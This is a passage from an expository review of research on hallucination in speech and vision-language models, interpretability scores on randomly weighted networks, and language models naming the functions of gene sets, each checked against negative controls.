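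Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases largely to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. Nobody speaks subtitlers' credits, so training on them would teach a model to write words that are not in the audio.

Misheard sounds explain only some of the text. "Meow" was among the common outputs, but the same recording often produced different words when the researchers changed its length. They cut or extended 200 files, and Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second clips, 12% of the ten-second clips and 62% of the thirty-second clips. Fewer than a third of the invented transcripts matched the original file's transcript.

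The errors also occur when recordings contain speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and others, who found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts of more than 13,000 clips. The clips came from recordings used to study aphasia, a language disorder. The errors were more common for speakers who paused longer.

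### Five versions of Whisper

Zolkepli compared three of OpenAI's Whisper models with two versions that the company Mesolitica had retrained for Malay, partly on audio without speech. The first three columns of numbers show how often each model wrote words when there was no speech. The last shows how often it correctly transcribed short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice.

| Model | Silence (42 clips) | Music (600) | Other sounds (1,168) | Spoken phrases recovered |
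|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malay version of turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

The "silence" clips contained faint room noise, and some of the music may have included singing. All three OpenAI models produced text for every clip if a lone full stop counts as text.

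Published rates vary widely because researchers count different things. For UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of street noise, *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counts any output and reports a rate of 99.97% for large-v3. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted only text that remained after the no-speech check and got 76.1%. With the same check, the small and medium Whisper models produced text for only 12.3% and 14.5% of the clips, so a larger model is not necessarily less likely to produce text when there is no speech.

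Wang and colleagues also tested a recogniser with a different design, Conformer-CTC, which wrote text for 13.52% of the clips. Recognisers of this type label each short slice of audio and have a "blank" label for slices that add no text, so labelling every slice blank gives an empty transcript. The result suggests that inductive bias affects how often a recogniser writes text for these clips, though the two recognisers' training data also differed.

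### Attention heads and retraining

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of Whisper's invented text in the decoder's attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens when the decoder chooses the next one. The decoder has 32 layers with 20 heads each. The researchers switched off the head with the same number in every layer, testing one number at a time, and found three numbers that contributed most to the invented text. Switching off all three, or 96 of the decoder's 640 heads, cut the rate of invented text from 99.97% to 24.10%, but errors on clear speech rose from 2.12% to 3.57% of words.

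They then switched the heads back on and retrained only those, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the rate was 15.51% and the error rate on clear speech was 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder for three passes cut the rate to 0.01% but raised the error rate on speech to 100%, which is what a recogniser would score if it output no text.

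Retraining these heads is enough to prevent most of the invented text, but this doesn't show that the fault lies in them. Zolkepli's experiments suggest that it lies elsewhere. In 15 comparisons with otherwise identical settings, retraining both the decoder's attention heads and its feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) always reduced invented text more than retraining the attention heads alone. This held only when the training data included recordings in which the stock phrases were actually spoken. The two papers used different training data and test audio, so it is still unclear where the fault lies.

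Training on non-speech audio alone can make a model write less overall without making it better at detecting speech. The Malay version of turbo produced the least text of any model in the table, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the turbo model it came from. Zolkepli therefore made 22,845 training clips in which a synthetic voice says the phrases Whisper tends to invent. Across 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they used these clips, adding them reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

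In the best run, large-v3 wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because Zolkepli chose that run from 66 by its results on the same tests, and the 2.4% is one clip out of 42. The model's average character error rate across 58 languages also rose from 0.305 to 0.398. The paired comparison is better evidence because it doesn't depend on selecting the best run.

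Other remedies don't change the model's weights, but they can also make it miss speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala removed a few patterns of decoder activity associated with invented text, which reduced how often large-v3 invented text on UrbanSound8K from 76.1% to 2.7%. Whisper then misclassified 2.9% of clear speech recordings as silent, up from 0.04%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when using sparse autoencoders to choose what to change.

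A separate speech detector can also remove silence before Whisper receives the audio. In recordings that mixed speech with other sounds, Barański and colleagues found that a good detector cut the share of transcripts with detectable invented text from 21.3% to 0.2%. But Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that the same kind of detector raised Whisper's error rate on whispered dictation from 10.1% to 51.4%.

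Newer audio models that answer questions in words can make the same mistake. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which eleven models received a recording without intelligible speech and were asked what the speaker says, a question that presupposes there is speech to report. Phi-4-Multimodal output "and subscribe for more videos!" and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a quotation about a movie. Only Step-Audio-2-Mini, whose answer was white noise, was marked correct. The marking was harsh, since "I don't know" and "static" also counted as errors.

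### Questions about missing pictures

Image models can lack evidence in several ways, and these test different abilities. If there is no picture, the model only has to notice that it has received only text. If the picture is blank or pure noise, the model has to recognise that it shows nothing useful. If the picture is the wrong one, the model has to compare it with the question, which is hardest when the picture is of the expected kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, *Seeing without Looking* describes models that usually answered "unknown" for noisy pictures but rarely for blacked-out ones.

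In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models without any images or any mention that images were missing. They use "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

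The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas license plate as BYR 3342 and the number of people in a crowd as 98. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers added an instruction of a kind common in benchmark tests: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." The instruction implies that there is a picture, though a careful reader might also take it as a reason to check for one. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than when the researchers accessed the models directly, but adding the false statement "Number of attachments: 1" raised the rate in the apps to a similar level.

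The exact rates depend on how the answers were marked. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every other answer counted as a mirage. A confident general answer would therefore count as a mirage even if it described no picture.

### Invented diseases

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: skin moles, heart traces, brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides. They made each request 200 times, again without attaching an image. Diagnoses of disease were much more common than normal findings or replies without a diagnosis, and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

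The prompt encouraged this by stating that one image was attached and asking for a "final diagnosis". The tendency to report disease may also reflect the medical images that people publish and discuss, which often show something wrong. Whatever the cause, a patient could receive an alarming diagnosis based on no image at all if an upload fails. A false all-clear is also possible. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 reported a missing chest X-ray as normal.

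### Benchmark scores without pictures

Mirages can be correct by chance or because the question gives away the answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six image and video benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. Without the images or videos, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The share varied from 60% to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

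These shares include correct guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70% with pictures could keep 71% of that score by guessing at random without them. The table uses the paper's counts for three multiple-choice benchmarks, and its last column shows the share calculated after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

| Model and benchmark | With pictures | Without | Guessing | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
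|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 20% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 20% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 25% | 55% | 35% |

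Without pictures, both models still did better than guessing, but the headline figures understate how much the pictures mattered. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without pictures was always higher than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, where the pictures added 37 and 40 percentage points.

Asadi and colleagues took a small language model (3 billion weights) that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On questions it hadn't been trained on, it outperformed every leading image model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists hadn't studied thousands of the benchmark's questions, so the comparison doesn't measure who is better at reading X-rays. The model's scores show that the wording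 of the questions and answer options contains strong shortcut features, like the hospital in the pneumonia experiment.

Asadi and colleagues deleted every benchmark question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without seeing the picture. This left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

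That low score partly results from how the questions were selected. If three models each guess independently among five options, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The method would therefore delete about half of the questions that require the picture. It would also tend to keep questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues rightly warn against treating scores on the remaining questions as absolute measures.

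### Pretending to see and being told to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the picture, benchmark designers often tell a model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with sending GPT-5.1 the same questions without mentioning the missing picture. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

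Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two modes. In their account, it reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, and otherwise behaves as if it had a picture and uses hidden regularities in the benchmark. The result shows that asking models to guess can fail to identify questions with textual clues. It is weaker evidence for two modes, because it comes from one model and one prompt wording, which also asked for a written reason.

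In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose a different distinction, between models that form a false internal image and models that answer only from habits of language. They trained simple classifiers to detect "mirage-like" answers from the internal activity of two open models. Given the difference in activity between two matched answers, the classifiers usually identified the mirage-like one, with up to 97% accuracy on a set of radiology questions.

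However, the model had the picture when it gave all these answers. Ben-Levi and colleagues called an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same one without the picture. An answer based on an X-ray could also get this label if the X-ray showed exactly what the question suggested. They present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work.

### Why training may reward mirages

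Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that mirages follow from the training objective. A standard image model learns to give the right answer A to a question Q about a picture V. The usual objective penalises it according to how improbable it considered the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that ignores pictures has an average penalty only slightly higher than the best model that uses them if the questions nearly give away the answers. The gap is

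H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the average uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" in 95% of training examples, and the picture always settles it. The uncertainty without the picture is 0.29 bits, so that is all a model can gain by looking. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, it could gain a full bit.

This part of the argument applies to some subjects more than others. Across the ten sets of questions that Ahmed and colleagues used, seeing the picture raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, so ignoring the pictures would greatly reduce accuracy on some sets.

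Ahmed and colleagues' second argument applies even to models that use pictures well. Ordinary training data contain no questions with missing or mismatched pictures, so the training objective never penalises a confident answer to such a question. They suppose that the model then answers as if it had the kind of picture that usually comes with the question. Since people tend to collect pictures that show something noteworthy, this would also explain the bias towards disease.

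### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), has two stages. The first trains the connection between the image encoder and the language model to identify which of five sets of pictures belongs to a question. In the second, called support completion, the model sees each question separately with the right picture, a black picture, a wrong picture from the same subject and a wrong picture from another subject. It learns to answer when it has the right picture and decline otherwise.

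They applied the method to ten open models, some more than once with different random starting points, for 15 training runs in all. On 1,000 new questions, the original models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong pictures. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%.

As a side effect, the models refused more often even when they were given the right picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average refusal rate rose from 2.6% to 14.8%, and the four runs ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. In a single run, InternVL3-8B's refusal rate reached 44.3%, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

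Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of training examples, using only the second stage, to find out which examples mattered. The table shows the mirage rate for each kind of unsuitable picture and the refusal rate for the right picture.

| Training examples | Black picture | Wrong, other subject | Wrong, same subject | Refusals, right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 24.6% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
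| Right pictures only | 100% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Right and black pictures | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 68.8% | 72.0% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of picture | 0% | 1.4% | 17.0% | 22.2% |

The second row is the best evidence that training can cause mirages, because extra training on only valid questions made them almost universal. Training on black pictures taught the model to decline only black pictures, and training it to refuse unanswerable questions did not carry over well to unsuitable pictures.

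The first stage seems less important than the theory behind it suggests. On its own, it raised this model's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The second stage alone gave a rate of 6.1% on the development questions, about the same as the 6.0% from one run of both stages. The paper's main theorem is also about a different formula from the one the first stage uses, and training with the theorem's formula left the mirage rate near its original level.

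Prompts also had a large effect. Telling the original Qwen model to answer directly doubled its overall rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Telling it to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut the rate to 7.0%, but the model then refused 38.0% of valid questions. After both training stages, the instruction to answer directly raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6% in the run tested, so training had made the model much less sensitive to the prompt's wording.

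### Checking the picture first

A separate program can check whether a picture fits the question before the model's answer reaches the user. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built such a program around CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. They tested it on requests to 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, with the same four kinds of picture that Ahmed and colleagues used.

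Three quarters of the requests came with unsuitable pictures, and the models should have declined them. Without the CLIP check, the models answered 76% to 100% of these requests, or 57.3% to 75.0% of all requests. With the check, they answered 10% of them, or 7.5% of all requests. The check correctly classified 83.5% of all requests as having a related, unrelated or blank picture.

Ahmed and colleagues found that the best detectors could prevent mirages in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as well as their training method did, but the model then gave fewer correct answers to valid questions. A detector can only block an answer, while retraining can also improve it. Retrained models can also be adjusted. In one run, making the model slightly less likely to begin a refusal cut unnecessary refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%.

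## Interpretability tools applied to untrained networks

Mai and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain their models' preferences. These are a tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network between its input and its output. Researchers usually want to find out which concepts a network has learned and how it uses them to reach an answer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so running the same tool on one is a natural negative control. Sparse autoencoders often get similar scores on trained and random networks, but finding patterns in noise does not fully explain this.

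### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Any one of them may be high for several unrelated subjects. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Each concept would be a particular combination of the numbers, called a direction, and only a few concepts would apply to any one token.

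A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z_1, z_2, …, z_m, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction d_j for each feature and tries to rebuild the original list by adding up the directions of the active features, plus a constant b:

x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m + b.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

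‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest features.

Suppose the list is (2, 2) and the decoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two features can rebuild the list with a strength of 2 each, and the third can do it alone with a strength of 2.83. The penalty is 4λ for the pair and 2.83λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that directions which rebuild many lists with a low penalty are the ones the model itself uses, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

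### Descriptions written by a language model

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most. They then test the description. In a method called fuzzing, a language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges, from the description alone, whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is an AUC, as in the pneumonia study, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

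A high score means that the description helps to predict when the feature is active, but the same description may also fit other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found that 101 of them had the label "plural nouns". Each could score well with that label, although the label doesn't distinguish them from one another.

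### Random weights, similar scores

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared five versions of each model they used from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. The embeddings in the table are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input to the first layer.

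| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Before training | Random | Random |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
| Partly randomised | Learned | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
| Noise control | A new random list each time a token occurs | Learned |

Heap and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on several layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

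In the largest model, the score curves of the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The 16 features that the paper shows for the trained network scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and the 16 for the noise control scored between 0.39 and 0.57. In the partly randomised network, a feature for the word "record" scored 0.97 and one for "contents" scored 0.93.

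The paper's title is a little too strong, because among the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. An earlier study of one-layer networks (Bricken et al., 2023) also found that the scores distinguished trained networks from random ones.

Some of the printed examples show that a description can score well and still be wrong. One feature of the partly randomised network responds almost entirely to the fragment "unted", as in "haunted" and "undaunted". Its description scored 0.93 but is about the fragment "ol". In the trained network, the description of a feature for "Kre", as in the surname Kreiger, scored 0.96 but is about words starting with "Re". The judge may have given credit for any similar-looking word fragment.

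Llama also wrote descriptions for the noise control, which had no pattern to describe. Most of them list several kinds of word, such as prepositions, articles and nouns, as if the mixture were a pattern. In one, Llama came close to stating that there was no pattern, writing "with no specific part of speech or grammatical function standing out". These descriptions resemble the false rules that models gave for random integers, but here the scoring step showed that they were spurious.

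### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A second kind of control keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the two controls test different sources of apparent interpretability. Randomising the language model tests whether the features reflect what the model learned, while randomising part of the autoencoder tests whether the autoencoder had to learn the model's features to score well.

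Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines. One fixes the decoder's directions at random values, another lets them move only slightly from random starting points, and the third fixes the encoder's weights. The table gives results for one common type of autoencoder with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
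|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as whether a review is positive, from the single most useful feature. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing the features can make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while still outputting French as the language Parisians speak. Descriptions were almost as accurate for the second autoencoder in the table (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90).

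The baselines come surprisingly close to fully trained autoencoders, but Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the two match. In their summary, they report baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 on both for the trained autoencoders. No single baseline achieved both scores, and picking the best one for each measure is a mild form of selection. Across several layers, models and types of autoencoder, the fully trained version was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

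The most successful baseline is only partly random, because training can change its directions as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). A direction can therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was at a right angle to it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could align the directions with concepts much more closely than chance would. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the scores don't depend much on how far the directions can turn.

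Researchers don't know a model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. They generated lists of 100 numbers, each by combining about 20 features from a set of 3,200, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

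People can also find meaning in random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others, in which the texts that most strongly activated a random direction showed a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two benchmark scores got worse at some settings as the autoencoder trained. The automated description score was repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs on the same autoencoder, though this doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

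### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results with a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which Bennett and others put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the task.

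A brain scan consists of thousands of small cubes called voxels. The analysis tested each one separately, so chance alone was likely to produce some false positives. The researchers deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with BERT, an older language model from Google, after giving it random weights. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the experimenters calculated the main directions in which the activations varied and tested whether each correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, as expected by chance from so many tests. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, would probably remove nearly all of them.

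A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, also did better than chance at predicting whether reviews were positive when it was trained on the same network. A correction for multiple comparisons doesn't remove this kind of result, because the accuracy may not be due to chance. "Wonderful" and "awful" produce different activations even in a random network, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. More data would only make the result more certain, and it still wouldn't show that the network has learned about sentiment.

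### Ranking a network among randomised copies

The paper's remedy is to change what the score is compared with. A researcher first applies the method to the real network and records a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. The researcher then makes B copies of the network with random weights, applies exactly the same method to each, and counts how many score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

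p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least as high) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 copies do as well as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04, because the real network is counted as one of the group. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If training made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would come first of 101 only about 1% of the time. Twenty copies are enough for a p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the real network, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

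The paper applies this test to three claims about what language models represent. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies. Only the middle layers beat the copies at predicting parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the third claim, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia 160M, and the randomised copies kept the learned embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained network's final layers did clearly better than that.

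BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite this result, because a test can miss a real difference and the trained network's advantage over the randomised copies tended to grow in later layers. What the test measures also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Randomising all of them shows whether training made a difference. If the researcher keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the rest, the test shows whether the later layers add anything to the embeddings.

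If the copies are fully random, the formula limits how often dead salmon artefacts occur but does not eliminate them, contrary to the paper's claim. A random network would still pass at the 5% level up to one time in twenty, and a researcher who tests many layers must still correct for multiple comparisons.

Even when an explanation beats random copies, other explanations may also fit. In an example from the paper, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output stays correct, which suggests that A alone produces it. Switching off A suggests the same about B. To see that both units affect the output, the researcher has to set each one to 1 separately while the input is 0 and observe that the output changes each time.

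### Structure that a random network passes on

The features of a random network are arguably not false positives, because the text it receives is not random even though its weights are. The word "record" enters the network with the same embedding each time it occurs, and the random layers turn it into similar activations. A feature that responds to "record" therefore reflects a real regularity in the activations, and its description is correct.

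Heap and colleagues show why random layers needn't destroy sparse structure in their inputs. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where z gives the strengths and D the directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions become WD, but the sparse strengths z are unchanged, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover them. Real networks also contain steps other than matrix multiplication, and in small experiments, random networks with such steps sometimes made their inputs look sparser, even when the inputs were pure noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more in language models.

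The noise control supports the objection. When each token gets a new random embedding every time it occurs, words are no longer linked to activations, and the description scores fall to chance. By this measure, the autoencoders and their descriptions pass a negative control on null data. They fail only as evidence that the network has learned something, much as the sensible-looking filters in an image network trained on random labels reflected the photographs rather than the task.

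The objection is less relevant to the partly random autoencoders, because the activations they were given came from a trained language model and contained learned structure. Those experiments instead cast doubt on the claim that a high-scoring autoencoder has found the particular units the model uses to compute.

Trained and random networks differ in ways that the usual scores don't measure. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained network, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring descriptions. One of these, in layer 20 of the largest model, responded to parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman, and its description scored 0.90. Consistent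 token embeddings alone can't explain why a feature groups these names together, so this feature is better evidence of learning than a higher-scoring feature for "record".

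## Biological claims checked against random sets of genes

Genomics experiments often produce a list of genes, such as the 20 whose activity changes most when cells receive a drug. Biologists then look for what the genes have in common, because genes that respond together often work together, and a shared function may explain what the drug does. A random set of genes should have no shared function except by coincidence, so it is a natural negative control for any method of finding shared functions.

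The usual method, enrichment analysis, compares the list with databases that group genes by function. Suppose a database covers 12,000 genes, of which 100 help to repair DNA. A random list of 20 genes would include 0.17 repair genes on average, and the chance of three or more is about 0.0006. Three repair genes would therefore be significant if the analyst tested only that group. But if the database has 2,000 groups of this size, a random list will share three or more genes with about one of them, so the analyst has to correct for the number of tests.

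Enrichment analysis can find only functions that its database already lists. *GeneAgent* (2025) notes that more and more studies concern gene sets that barely overlap with known functions. Language models are trained on a much wider literature, so biologists have begun using them instead.

### A model that usually declined

In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2023) asked five language models to name the main function of a set of genes, explain the choice and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. They used 100 sets from the Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions. For each set, they also made a half-random version, with half of its genes replaced by random ones, and a fully random version.

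GPT-4 gave zero confidence to 87% of the random sets and declined to name them. In the version that Hu and colleagues published in *Nature Methods* in 2025, it gave medium or high confidence to 96% of the real sets, so it was not rejecting every set. The other four models, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2 70B, were often confident about random sets, though all but Llama 2 lowered their confidence significantly when some or all of the genes were random. In one example, Llama 2 gave the real, half-random and random sets all a confidence of 0.87, while GPT-4 gave them 0.92, 0.80 and 0.

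Parts of the instructions favored finding a shared process. The model was asked to analyze the processes "performed by this system of interacting proteins", which presupposes that the proteins (the products of the genes) work together, and the only worked example had a confidence score of 0.96. But the model was also told to lower its score if only a few genes took part in the process, and to answer "System of unrelated proteins" with a score of 0.00 if it could not identify a prominent process.

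All five models received this option, so the wording alone can't explain why GPT-4 used it so much more. Skill at naming doesn't explain it either, because GPT-3.5 named real sets about as well as GPT-4 but was much worse at judging its own answers. Similarly, permission to answer "random" helped four of the five models with number series but did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Hu and colleagues also ran enrichment analysis on the random sets. It found nothing significant in 85% of them in the 2023 version and in 73% in the published version, which used different software. GPT-4 did better than either. Both analyses corrected for multiple tests at the 5% level, which should have left about 95% of random sets without a finding, so the standard method also produced more false positives than intended. A match can pass the threshold with very little overlap. In the 2023 version, the best database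 match for one cluster of 13 proteins passed with only one shared gene.

Enrichment analysis also found a function in nearly all of the half-random sets, but this was not necessarily a mistake, because half of the genes in those sets did share one. For 300 gene clusters from real experiments, GPT-4 named a function for 135 and declined to name one for the rest, while enrichment analysis named one for 229. It is hard to judge how well GPT-4 did here, because nobody knows how many of the clusters have a shared function.

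### Later models and longer answers

In *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for GPT-4o and asked it for up to five functions per set. They started with 4,146 real gene sets and replaced the genes with random ones in steps of 5%. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 0.75 for the real sets to 0.69 for the fully random ones. It rarely declined to name a function, giving more than 99% of the maximum number at every step.

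That differs sharply from GPT-4's 87%, but both the model and the prompt had changed. Asking for up to five functions may lead a model to expect several.

Tan and colleagues added a statistical test of the model's answers. They converted written descriptions of the genes and of each proposed function into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then tested whether the function was closer to the genes in the set than to other genes. The share of proposed functions that passed fell from 83.2% for real sets to 43.2% for half-random sets and 6.4% for random ones. The descriptions therefore contained enough information to reject most of the false functions, but GPT-4o's confidence scores hardly reflected it.

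In *PathGround* (2026), Ye tested a different model, GPT-4.1, on 229 gene sets built from known pathways, which are groups of genes that carry out a process together. Ye asked the model to name three to five pathways for each set, each containing several of the listed genes. Ye counted a pathway as supported if it contained at least three of the listed genes and the overlap either was statistically significant or made up 8% of the list.

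Of the pathways that GPT-4.1 named, 96.7% existed but only 70.8% had enough support. Pathways that Ye picked at random from the databases had support 4.8% of the time. One list contained 15 genes from a pathway that cells use to release energy and three genes connected with interferon, a protein involved in immune defence. For that list, GPT-4.1 named "Interferon Signaling", to which only two of the genes belonged.

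Requiring two genes instead of three raises the support rate to 84.6%, and requiring five lowers it to 49.9%. The request for at least three pathways may have encouraged GPT-4.1 to pad its answers, but padding was rarely necessary, because enrichment analysis returned five pathways per set and 97.9% of them had support.

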